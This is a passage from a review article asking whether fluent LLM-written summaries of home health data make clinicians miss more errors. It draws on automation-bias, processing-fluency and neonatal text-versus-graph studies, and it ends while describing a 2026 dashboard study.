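# Do Fluent AI-Written Summaries of Patient Data Make Clinicians Miss More Errors?

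## Patient-generated data, written summaries and automation bias

Patient-generated health data are readings and records that patients collect outside the clinic, such as home blood pressure, glucose, sleep and activity. Clinicians usually see them as tables or charts. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now turn the same numbers into narrative summaries. Clinicians can take in these summaries quickly, but may also find them easy to accept without checking the underlying numbers, a tendency that researchers who study how people work with automated systems call automation bias.

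It is unclear whether clinicians miss more errors when they read such summaries than when they read charts. No published study appears to have deliberately inserted errors into summaries of patient-generated data and compared clinicians who read them with clinicians who read charts. Much of the evidence therefore comes from other tasks, such as prescribing, and is relevant only if those findings also apply to reading summaries.

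### Why clinicians struggle with the data

Definitions of patient-generated health data differ on borderline cases, but those below all include home blood pressure. The US government's health IT office defines them as health-related data that come from patients outside the clinical setting and help address a health concern, as quoted in *Clinician Perspectives and Design Implications in Using Patient-Generated Health Data*. *Unleashing the Potential for Patient-Generated Health Data (PGHD)* lists symptoms, treatment history and the ability to move alongside vital signs. Pakianathan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers and Enablers to Integrating Patient-Generated Health Data in Shared Decision-Making*, also include records that family members and other caregivers keep, but exclude patient-reported outcomes, which are patients' own accounts of their health, often given on questionnaires.

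Pakianathan and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on patient-generated data and found that the most prominent barriers concerned how the data reach the clinician: missing standards, poor links to the medical record and no access. Lack of time and tools came next. Some sleep clinicians had to type in every data point from a patient's app by hand, and many others kept to paper diaries because commercial trackers did not export data. Volume is also a difficulty. A patient who measures blood pressure twice a day for six months arrives with more than 350 readings, not counting steps or sleep data. Different patients use different apps, so a clinician has little chance to learn how far to trust each one. Patients also choose what to share, and some clinicians were uneasy with anything less than the whole dataset.

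Clinicians have to review patient-generated data within a short visit. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Islambouli et al., 2026), one cardiac rehabilitation clinician put a consultation at 20 minutes. Charts still take effort to read, because consumer devices use measures, time scales and visual conventions that clinicians know less well than laboratory results. It is also unclear who should review the data and how often. *A sociotechnical approach to defining clinical responsibilities for patient-generated health data* describes a hospital workgroup in which clinicians wanted patients to know that nobody was watching the data in real time. One clinician proposed a weekly review of overall glucose trends, which is the sort of task people would like to use AI summaries for.

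### How a model turns readings into sentences

The basic procedure is simple. Software gathers the readings for a chosen period, adds some details about the patient, and sends both to an LLM with written instructions about what to cover. In the dashboard that Pakianathan and colleagues built, the model received activity, blood pressure, sleep and sitting time, and its output picked out trends, anomalies and comparisons with World Health Organization recommendations. A clinician could ask for anything from one week to a year and get a fresh summary. (Theirs came as bullet points. Many summaries of this kind do not flow as prose at all, which matters for any claim about fluency.)

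A model that turns patient readings into text can write something false, or it can write only true things and leave out the one that matters. Unless the software calculates the averages separately and supplies them, the model produces the figures as it writes, and a wrong figure reads as smoothly as a right one. One clinician using the dashboard noticed a summary that mentioned stages of high blood pressure for a patient whose readings did not reach the cut-off. A year of readings cannot fit into three paragraphs, so every summary leaves out nearly all of them, but leaving out an important fact is a fault in the text, whoever reads it.

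Summaries can also come from outside the clinic. A June 2026 viewpoint article by Xie, Liu and Liu, *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, points to consumer products such as ChatGPT Health and Fitbit's AI health coach, which can combine wearable data with what users type in. Patients may then arrive with an interpretation already written by a system that the clinic neither chose nor configured. The article lists the misreading of accurate information as one of the risks.

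### One week of blood pressure

Accurate information can mislead. In a hypothetical example, a patient measures her systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, every morning and evening for a week. Her clinic treats a home average of 135 or more as too high, and its clinicians would also want to act if her morning readings stayed around 150.

| Day | Morning | Evening |
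|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 114 |
| 2 | 148 | 116 |
| 3 | 152 | 118 |
| 4 | 149 | 115 |
| 5 | 151 | 117 |
| 6 | 147 | 113 |
| 7 | 153 | 119 |

The mornings average 150, the evenings 116, and the whole week 133. An LLM might reasonably write that "home pressure averaged 133, below the 135 threshold." This is true, and a clinician who distrusts it and redoes the sum will get 133 and feel reassured. But the closest of the patient's fourteen readings, 119 and 147, are each 14 points away from that average, which also hides seven high mornings in a row.

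A chart that plots mornings and evenings as separate lines makes the problem clear without any arithmetic. Both lines are flat, but they are more than 30 points apart, and one is well above the threshold. A chart of daily averages would hide the high morning readings about as well as the sentence does, because its line only varies between 130 and 136. A better sentence ("mornings averaged 150, evenings 116") would reveal them faster than either chart. So part of the apparent difference between prose and charts comes from how informative the selected data are.

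Now suppose the model gets the average wrong and writes 123 instead of 133. This time the text contains a false claim, and anyone who checks it against the readings can catch it. But both numbers are below 135, so a clinician who goes only by the threshold will leave the treatment unchanged either way, and correcting the average will not help the patient.

### Automation bias, omission errors and left-out facts

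Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, use a long-standing definition of automation bias, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The clinician uses the output as a mental shortcut instead of properly examining the patient's information. The idea comes largely from research on aviation and process control. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found the bias in both novices and experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, judge that evidence of automation bias in work done with generative AI has accumulated. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of a tendency towards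 "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

Over-reliance, as distinct from reliance, means accepting a wrong output when the person could have known better. A clinician who accepts the incorrect figure of 123 when the readings are one click away has over-relied, but one who receives only the paragraph has not, because she had no way to know it was wrong. A clinician who accepts the correct figure of 133 and looks no further has not strictly over-relied either, but she has let a sentence replace her own search of the data, which is what automation bias means.

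The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a clinician acts on wrong output. For example, she reads 123, concludes that the treatment is working better than it is, and lowers the dose. In an omission error, she fails to notice or act on something because it is missing from the system's output. For example, she reads 133, sees nothing about mornings, and moves on.

Omission errors are easy to confuse with left-out facts, partly because both involve something missing. A fact is left out when the summary is written, but a clinician makes an omission error when reading it. If our clinician glances at the chart and notices what the summary left out about the mornings, no omission error has occurred, even though the summary is still incomplete. A count of left-out facts in a batch of summaries therefore cannot give the number of patients clinicians will overlook.

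Software doesn't cause every error that people miss while using it. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 medical students a set of simulated cases, each with one dangerous prescription. When no software was checking the orders, the students missed the error in 49.1% of cases. When the software failed to flag the error and raised a false alert about a safe medicine, they missed it in 77.8%. Most of those misses would presumably have happened anyway, so the effect of the faulty software is the difference, about 29 percentage points. The study tested students and pop-up warnings, but research on written summaries needs a baseline too, because clinicians also overlook things in charts.

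### What counts as a miss

That baseline is harder to define for summaries than for prescriptions. With prescriptions, the students had the same error to find whether or not the software was on. A summary can contain false claims, but a chart that plots the readings correctly contains no claim about what they show overall, so its reader can only misread it or overlook something in it. If researchers change 133 to 123 in the summary, they can count how many of its readers notice, but readers of the chart have no equivalent error to find. Researchers could misplot a few points to give them one, but that would test whether people notice a faulty plot, which is a different skill.

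Even among readers of summaries, catching an error in the summary is a poor measure of catching the patient's problem. Suppose one clinician recalculates the average, corrects 123 to 133, and concludes that all is well. Another ignores the average, opens the readings and notices the problem in the morning readings. The first would pass a test of error detection and the second would fail it, even though only the second found what matters for the patient.

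A fair comparison needs an outcome that both formats share, and the natural candidate is whether the reader recognises that a patient needs action. Researchers can use the full data to decide which patients do before anyone writes a summary or draws a chart. The miss rate is then the share of those patients whom readers fail to flag, a measure that applies equally to prose, pictures or a mixture. Because a clinician who flags everybody has a miss rate of zero, a study also has to include patients who need no action and count how often readers flag them by mistake. Testing whether readers detect planted errors is still useful, since it helps to explain why readers of a summary went wrong.

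### Three comparisons that people confuse

With the outcome fixed, the choice of comparison still matters. The most literal design gives some clinicians only the paragraph and others only the chart. If those who read the paragraph miss more patients like the one above, the most likely reason is that it left out the morning readings. A badly written note with the same average would have hidden just as much. The study would therefore provide some evidence about replacing charts with summaries, but almost no evidence about fluent writing.

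Many real dashboards would add a summary and keep the chart, so the relevant comparison is between charts with text and charts alone. Pakianathan and colleagues made this comparison, but they measured workload, trust and confidence, not missed problems. Both groups of readers have the same data, but the summary might change how they look at it. Someone who reads a sentence about mornings might go straight to the right part of the chart, while someone who reads a reassuring sentence about the average might not check the chart at all. We can't tell which will happen from a study that removes the chart.

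To learn whether fluency itself does harm, researchers have to compare fluent text with plain text that contains the same facts, omissions and errors. For example, they could compare "Average 133; threshold 135; below threshold" with a polished paragraph that reports the same result. Any difference in the number of errors clinicians miss would then come from the writing. Of the three comparisons, only this one isolates the effect of fluency, but it doesn't test whether either version is better than a chart.

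The main views disagree about which of these differences matters. One holds that fluent prose makes clinicians check less carefully, because text that is easy to read feels more likely to be true (psychologists call this ease processing fluency). Another holds that written summaries help, because a sentence can point out a pattern that a hurried clinician would have missed in a chart. The third holds that the time and effort needed to check a sentence against the readings matter more than its style. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) supports this view, as it found automation bias typically in tasks where the output was hard to verify.

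## The case that fluent prose makes clinicians miss more errors

People who worry about fluent summaries usually start from how a busy reader decides what to check. A clinician with 20 minutes can't test every sentence against the readings, so she looks for signs of error, such as a clumsy phrase, a hedge or a gap in the account. LLM prose rarely has any of these, even when it is wrong. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that polished writing used to be a rough but usable sign of competence, because producing it took education and editing. LLMs now produce it with almost no effort, but readers still trust it as much as before, which they call the "Fluency Trap". Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, similarly describe users as "conflating stylistic polish with epistemic reliability".

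This argument has four parts, and some could be true even if others are false. Fluent text might seem truer than it is, discourage checking, change what a clinician notices in the chart beside it, or hide omissions. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and very little of it comes from studies of clinicians.

### Easy reading and judged truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in red or blue, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. A statement's colour is no evidence of its truth, so the ease of reading must have made the difference. The usual explanation is that people mistake ease of reading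 for familiarity, and take familiarity as a sign of truth.

The effect in that experiment was small. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, put it at d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations and 0.2 already counts as small. Effects in the other legibility experiments they list vary widely, with one at 0.12, one at 0.51 and one between 1.09 and 1.65. The experiment with the largest effects used feedback to retrain people on what easy reading signified, so it is weak evidence about untrained readers.

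In that retraining, the researchers always showed true statements in faint colours and false ones in strong colours, and told participants after each answer whether they had got it right. Participants then judged new statements in faint colours as more likely to be true. So the link between ease of reading and perceived truth isn't fixed. A clinician who kept finding errors in fluent summaries might learn to distrust fluency, but she would have to find the errors herself, because nobody tells her when she has missed one.

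Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and its effect is better established. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements they had encountered before as somewhat truer than new ones (g = 0.37, on nearly the same scale as d), even after a correction for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. Clinicians normally read a summary only once, though, so repetition would matter mainly if the same sentence were copied from the patient's app into a referral letter and then into the notes.

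How easy a text is to read also seems to affect whether people notice errors in it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, printed such questions in an easy or a difficult font, and fewer people were misled when the font was difficult. Boskovic (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, a write-up for a university course, gives the original counts as 15 of 17 people misled with the easy font and 8 of 15 with the difficult one, a large difference between two very small groups. The difficult font also reduced correct answers to a question with nothing wrong in it, so readers may simply have become warier of their first thought. A clinician who became wary in the same way would catch more of the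 summaries with errors but also doubt more of the accurate ones.

Hard-to-read text doesn't reliably make people think harder. A famous experiment found that people were better at solving counterintuitive maths problems when the font was unclear. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on solution rates.

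A more basic problem with applying these results to summaries is that a legible colour is different from well-written prose. Some experiments come closer to testing style. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, includes one in which people judged sayings that rhymed to be more accurate than versions that didn't, though only five of the review's 30 experiments concerned health care. But processing fluency is about ease, and LLM prose isn't obviously the easier format. "Average 133; threshold 135; below threshold" may well take less effort to read than a polished paragraph with the same content, and a clean chart may take less effort than either. If so, under this theory, the terse line should seem truer than the paragraph, the opposite of what people who worry about prose expect.

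Zhang and colleagues tested AI-written text. Their 81 participants gave fluent fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .43). So readers with no other cue could not tell true from false. But the study didn't compare fluent text with clumsy text, so it can't show that fluency caused the failure. Participants might have done just as badly with clumsy fabrications on the same topics.

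### Length and assured wording

The evidence is stronger for two features of LLM prose, its length and its confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people LLM answers to exam-style and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one set of experiments, 179 participants saw explanations of three lengths. A typical long explanation from GPT-3.5, one of the models, ran to 115 words and a short one to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

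Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The models' internal confidence, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 or higher.

People also trusted an answer more when the explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' judgements of the answers improved, so readers can use hedges that reflect the model's actual confidence. Hedging may not help with the blood pressure summary, though, because the average of 133 was correct, and an honest statement of confidence in it would not reveal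 the high morning readings.

Most of these participants also had no way to tell whether the LLM was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose its answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time. The trivia instructions prohibited looking anything up. Clinicians, by contrast, have medical training and can check the readings with one click, and the experiments don't show whether a longer summary would make them less likely to do so.

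Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question in *Critical or Compliant?*, because they planted errors and asked readers to find them. Each of 800 online workers saw an image with a short text, an AI model's moral judgement of the situation, and the model's step-by-step explanation. The researchers had edited many of the explanations to remove a step, add a contradiction or insert an invented detail. Separately, they changed a few words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "obvious"), without changing the reasoning.

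Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Those figures appear to include error-free explanations, because readers caught the three kinds of planted error about 58% of the time on average. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be harmless or even welcome. Still, this is the best evidence that confident wording makes people scrutinise a text less.

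The confident tone had no clear effect on how much readers agreed with the judgement or said they trusted the system. If clinicians respond the same way, a hospital could survey its staff about their trust in AI summaries and find nothing unusual, even though they were checking the summaries less.

Readers' trust in a text may depend at least as much on what they know about its origin as on how well it reads. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), an experiment on research abstracts, LLM involvement had its largest effects on how clear and concise readers found the text, and less consistent effects on trust. Readers who didn't know how much an LLM had contributed were neutral about trusting an abstract, while those who did know were positive, even when an LLM had written all of it.

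### When the words and the chart disagree

A summary sentence next to a chart works much like a title. Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018), in *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, showed people the same chart under titles that favoured opposite sides of an argument. Viewers took opposing messages from the chart but still tended to consider it neutral. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment* (2019), included titles that flatly contradicted the chart. More people noticed bias with these titles, but a majority still saw the chart as impartial, and what people remembered of its message matched the title more often than the data.

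This result is important to the view that prose does harm because it means that keeping the chart on the screen may not be enough to prevent missed errors. Suppose a chart of morning and evening readings is headed "Home blood pressure below threshold". Some clinicians would presumably notice that the upper line on the chart contradicts the heading, and object. Others might look at the chart, feel that they had checked, and remember the patient's blood pressure as fine.

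It is hard to guess how many would do so. The charts concerned controversial public issues, and viewers recalled their gist rather than using them to make a decision, such as choosing a dose. The earlier experiment found no significant change in people's attitudes, so a slanted title may change what viewers think a chart shows without changing what they do. A good title should also draw attention to the right line, since a bad one can draw it away from the data.

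### No gap where a fact is missing

If a patient stops measuring her blood pressure in the evenings, a table will have a column of empty cells and a chart will have a line that breaks off, but a written summary leaves no visible gap. A summary might also say, "Her pressure rose during a week of poor sleep and settled as her sleep improved." Because this is a complete story with a cause, a reader has no particular reason to ask whether she also missed her tablets that week.

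Two recent papers on health misinformation make related arguments. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that an AI answer can combine strong evidence, weak evidence and the model's own filler in one paragraph without marking which is which. *Generative AI and health misinformation* argues that a causal story helps people connect separate facts, which makes a false claim within the story easier to absorb and harder to correct. Both arguments are about the general public, and neither paper tests clinicians.

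Park and colleagues offer some experimental support. Their readers reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so the true detection rates are lower than these figures. Of the readers given incomplete explanations, 27.5% missed the flaw and then agreed with the judgement or trusted the system, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. The readers could see both the image and the text, so in principle they could have worked out what was missing.

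A missing step in an argument isn't quite the same as a missing fact about a patient. Some readers may have thought the step too obvious to need stating, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody would think that about an unmentioned run of morning readings at 150. But these readers could see the whole scenario, while a clinician may not know that anything was left out.

A hospital also can't count on a second AI model to find what the first one left out. In tests by Park and colleagues, six models caught between 30% and 68% of the omissions and did better on contradictions. A model told to look specifically for omissions caught 90% of them, but it also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

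This seems to be the most convincing part of the case, but it counts against free-form paragraphs rather than fluency. A badly written paragraph hides a missing fact just as a well-written one does. A form with fixed slots for "morning average" and "evening average" would show a blank if the model had nothing to put there, however well written the other entries were. A clinic could therefore fix the problem by using such a form, without making the writing worse.

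### Framing, and the summaries that patients bring

A summary can also mislead through its wording, even if every statement in it is true. "Pressure averaged 133, just under the threshold" and "pressure averaged 133, within target" report the same number, but only the first suggests that it needs a second look. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy* (Goodman, Yi and Morgan, 2024), a short opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, makes this general argument and warns that LLM summaries may lean towards what the user seems to expect. For example, a summary of a patient's earlier admissions could stress different things depending on whether the request mentions a possible heart attack or possible pneumonia.

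The article also describes a summary that added "fever" to a record of chills and a dry cough. A doctor would expect fever alongside these symptoms in pneumonia, so the one-word error makes the story more coherent and could lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The example illustrates why the most dangerous errors might also be the hardest to notice, but the article did not test whether doctors would be misled.

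Xie and colleagues raise a further difficulty with summaries that patients bring to a visit. They argue that consumer health models produce coherent, personal narratives "whose surface fluency may exceed their reasoning reliability", and that these can shape how a patient understands her symptoms and options before she sees anyone. They imagine a patient with high blood pressure who arrives with a summary stating that her blood pressure control has worsened and that she needs stronger treatment. To evaluate this, the clinician needs to know which dates it covers and whether it is based on a validated home monitor, a wearable's estimate, numbers typed in by hand or a trend inferred from incomplete data.

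In their other example, a model analyzes a diabetic patient's glucose data and suggests more insulin. The endocrinologist advises against it because she knows about recent episodes of low blood sugar that the data didn't capture. The model's advice could be reasonable given the data it had, and a clinician who checked the summary only against that data would find nothing wrong with it.

Xie and colleagues want developers to disclose which model wrote a summary, what data it used and which conclusions it inferred. When that information is missing, clinicians should treat the summary as something the patient has told them, not as clinical evidence. Xie and colleagues state that their framework is conceptual and that nobody has validated it. They also describe conflicts that might make clinicians check more. If two apps disagree about the same patient, or one contradicts the clinician's own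 judgement, she has a reason to open the data. A fluent summary that agrees with what she already thought seems more likely to go unchecked.

### From lay readers to clinicians

Most experiments so far have used students or online workers, who read short texts about matters they weren't responsible for. Clinicians know what blood pressure readings usually look like and answer for their decisions, which probably makes some difference. But Ye and colleagues report that repetition makes statements seem truer even to people with relevant knowledge, and even when researchers reward accuracy.

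Research on radiologists suggests something similar. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to routine practice.

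This experiment also complicates the case against fluent prose. The radiologists saw a suggested category, not a persuasive paragraph, and many followed it anyway, so automation bias can occur without good writing. Fluent prose might add to the bias, or a bare number from a system that seems competent might already cause most of it.

Sánchez says it is plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but that none of the studies he identified tested this directly. His review excluded preprints and one person selected the studies, so it could have missed such a test. Even so, no published experiment appears to have given clinicians fluent and plain versions of the same summary and counted the errors they missed. One recent study varied how a clinical AI system delivered its explanations, including a more empathic style, and critics responded that such a style could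 make bad advice harder to question. In *Authors' Reply*, Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree that this is a risk and say that their study did not evaluate whether people relied on the system appropriately.

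## The case that written summaries help: experiments comparing text with charts

Written summaries may help because clinicians can look at a chart and still miss what it shows. Data from a monitor or wearable are full of noise, gaps and small movements, and someone has to decide which of them matter. Whoever writes a good summary has already done part of that work. Unlike the worry about fluent prose, this view can be supported with experiments in which clinicians saw patient data in both formats and then chose what to do. The best of them used hospital monitor data from neonatal intensive care and no LLMs, so they are only indirect evidence for home readings. Two studies from 2026 are much closer to the subject, but neither scored clinicians' decisions.

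### Text against trend graphs in neonatal intensive care

In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) recruited 40 neonatal intensive care staff, eight from each of five groups ranging from junior nurses to senior doctors. In each case, the staff saw what had happened to a baby over about 40 minutes and picked the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18. Half of the cases appeared as trend graphs and half as text passages, which two experts had written to describe the baby's physiological state without interpreting it.

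The staff chose more of the appropriate actions with text than with graphs, and they took no longer. Most still said they preferred the graphs, so a hospital that chose a format by asking its staff might have picked the one they used less well.

A second experiment added text written by a computer. Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, tested 35 staff at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh, including every junior and senior doctor on the neonatal unit. Twelve of the 35 had taken part in the earlier study about three years before. The researchers built 24 scenarios from real recordings of about 45 minutes each. In 21 of them the baby needed a specific intervention, such as a change in oxygen or help with temperature, and in the other three it did not. Each person saw eight scenarios in each format, with no repeats. They had three minutes per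 scenario, which was enough in all but 10 of 840 cases.

Three clinicians decided in advance which of the 18 actions would help each baby, which could do harm and which would make no difference. A participant's score was the share of helpful actions chosen minus the share of harmful ones, so a perfect score was 1. Someone who picked one of two helpful actions and two of 13 harmful ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35. This score comes close to the shared outcome measure needed to compare formats fairly.

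| Staff group | Graphs | Human-written text | Computer-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses (8) | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses (9) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors (9) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors (9) | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All staff (35) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Human-written text did best overall and in three of the four groups. Its lead over the graphs was statistically significant when van der Meulen and colleagues compared just those two formats, but the test across all three fell slightly short of significance (p = .060). The overall lead of 0.06 is about half the typical spread between participants. Junior nurses seem to have gained most, but there were only eight of them, and the differences between staff groups could easily be due to chance. Computer-written text and graphs scored about the same. The format again made no clear difference to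 speed, and participants took 73 to 79 seconds on average to choose their first appropriate action.

Readers of the human-written text chose a larger share of the actions the babies needed than readers of the graphs did, but the share of their choices that were appropriate did not differ significantly. The advantage therefore seems to have come from missing fewer needed actions rather than making fewer wrong choices, which is encouraging if the main worry is missed problems. Scores were low in every format, and even with the best text, these clinicians were far from choosing everything the baby needed and nothing harmful.

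### What the writers had already done for the reader

The words themselves may not have produced the advantage. A consultant and two experienced nurses each drafted every summary, then agreed on a single text. A computer scientist read the results and recommended changes wherever they seemed to contain clinical interpretation. Even so, the writers had to leave out or label readings caused by faults such as a slipped probe, and they concentrated on obvious, sustained changes. Staff who saw the graphs had to do this sorting themselves, within three minutes.

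The same three clinicians also decided which actions counted as appropriate. Even if they tried to keep the answers out of the text, they knew what mattered for each baby, and this probably influenced what they included. The graphs marked the same events that the human-written text mentioned, but they were not filtered in the same way. A cleaned-up graph might have worked just as well as the text.

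The neonatal summaries also differ from what an LLM typically writes about home readings. They gave times and values and left the judgement to the reader, whereas "below the 135 threshold" already contains a judgement, which a reader can disagree with only if she stops to form her own. Neither experiment inserted errors into the text. Van der Meulen and colleagues didn't tell participants that a computer had written some of it, and no participant indicated that they had noticed. The scores therefore measure how well people understood a description, and are very weak evidence of how far they would defer to a machine that had made a mistake.

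Human-written summaries of this quality were impractical on a ward. Reiter, Gatt and colleagues report in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* that some of the summaries in the 2005 experiment took several hours to write. The practical question was whether software could select the facts as well as the experts had.

### How BT-45 wrote its summaries

The program that wrote the computer text, BT-45, was a prototype from a research project called BabyTalk. Portet, Reiter and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data*, describe it as a combination of signal processing, medical reasoning and language generation. It worked in four stages:

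1. It searched the signals for patterns such as spikes and trends.
2. It grouped related events into larger ones. For example, three attempts to insert a line, each followed by its removal, became one failed procedure.
3. It ranked events by medical importance, looked for causal links between them and selected what to include.
4. It turned the selected events into sentences.

BT-45 was much less able than an LLM to make up a reading, because it built its sentences from events that earlier stages had detected. Most of its faults were in how it selected and arranged information. It also chose very different events from the experts. When Reiter and colleagues compared the events mentioned in the two kinds of text, the average overlap was only 0.21, where 1 means identical. Greater overlap didn't predict a smaller gap in scores, so including more of the experts' facts would not necessarily have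 helped, and it probably mattered which facts were missing.

Reiter and colleagues then broke the scores down by the main action each baby needed. In five of the eight kinds of scenario, people did about as well with BT-45's text as with the experts' text, or slightly better. The other three kinds account for the difference:

| What the baby needed | Human-written text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
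| Staff to adjust the monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Help with temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The gap for monitoring equipment arose because BT-45 gave low importance to readings that looked like sensor faults. That makes sense when a baby needs treatment, but in these scenarios the faults were the problem, and the program had filtered them out. In one example, the experts described spikes in the oxygen and carbon dioxide traces and "several episodes of artefact", while BT-45's text included a single oxygen spike and did not identify any reading as a fault.

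This was in effect an unplanned test of omitted facts. The loss of 0.37 is about six times the average difference between human-written text and graphs, but it comes from only three scenarios, which the researchers singled out after seeing the results. The participants also had no chart to check. The result supports the claim that an omission can do serious damage when a summary replaces the data, but it can't show whether people would have found the faults with a graph beside the text.

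The temperature scenarios are more like the earlier example of a patient with high morning readings. BT-45 tended to describe core temperature in one place and toe temperature in another. The experts described them together, writing of one baby that he was warm centrally while his toe temperature drifted down from 34 to 33.3. Here the two texts contained much the same information, but readers of BT-45's version had to work out the contrast themselves, just as readers given separate morning and evening figures would have to subtract one from the other.

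BT-45's text was also less useful when little had happened and the baby needed no intervention. Reiter and colleagues think this is because the system was better at describing events than at giving an overview. A clinician who reads a list of minor events without being told that the baby is stable may feel she ought to do something. For patients with months of mostly uneventful home readings, this could lead to many unnecessary phone calls.

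### When readers noticed that the text didn't add up

Some participants' unprompted comments on the text are relevant to the worry that fluent writing hides errors. BT-45 sometimes reported two falls in a value but omitted the rise between them. In one case, blood oxygen "suddenly decreased" to 8.1 and, two sentences later, decreased to 9.3. Participants complained that this made no sense. The program had correctly classified the rise as a sensor fault, but omitting it left a visible contradiction in the text.

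The experts' text had similar problems. One passage had a baby's temperature falling to 35.4 and later falling to 35.7, but Reiter and colleagues report that no participant complained about such inconsistencies in the human-written text. They suggest that the distance between the two statements might explain the difference. Another possibility is that people read the better-written text more charitably. The experiment was not designed to test this, and spontaneous comments are weak evidence, but we would expect to see something like this if good writing made people less alert to mistakes.

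The same experiment therefore gives some support to both sides. People made better decisions with the more coherent text, but may also have been less likely to notice when it contradicted itself. An LLM summarising the same data would probably write a smooth transition between the two falls, making the text easier to read but removing the clue that something was missing.

Participants also asked for better layout in both kinds of text, especially bullet lists of laboratory results, so clinicians who do well with text may not want it in paragraphs. The project later moved to a different task. *Automatic generation of natural language nursing shift summaries in neonatal intensive care* (Hunter, Freer and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that wrote summaries of a nurse's shift from the electronic patient record, covering the baby's breathing and circulation.

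### Text and charts together

Ehud Reiter, who worked on BT-45, writes about these studies in his blog post *Text or Graphics?*. He notes that computer-written text and graphs were equally effective on average, but that text worked better for some sets of data and graphs for others. He argues that combining them is usually best. Words are better for abstract matters such as causes and doubts about data quality, while graphics may be better for locating something in a complex picture.

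This is sensible advice, but the neonatal experiments didn't test it. Each participant saw either text or graphs, and van der Meulen and colleagues left the value of showing both for further research. Reiter also had a commercial interest in the combination, because he worked for Arria, a company whose software produces annotated graphs. In a comment below the post, one of the researchers behind a 2016 experiment on decisions with uncertain information offers some support, reporting that adults did 44% better with text and graphics than with graphics alone. They were also more confident in their judgements. But that experiment wasn't about clinicians reading patient data.

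Showing the chart alongside the written summary gives clinicians the information they need to catch a bad summary, but only if they use the chart to check the summary and not just for reassurance. How they divide their attention between the two therefore matters at least as much as whether both are on the screen.

### A year of home data, with and without LLM summaries

Pakianathan and colleagues recruited 16 professionals who worked in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling, and gave each of them six invented patients with a year of synthetic data on activity, blood pressure, sleep and sitting time. The participants saw charts with an LLM's bullet-point summaries for three patients and charts alone for the other three. They spent about five to seven minutes on each patient and adjusted a draft exercise plan.

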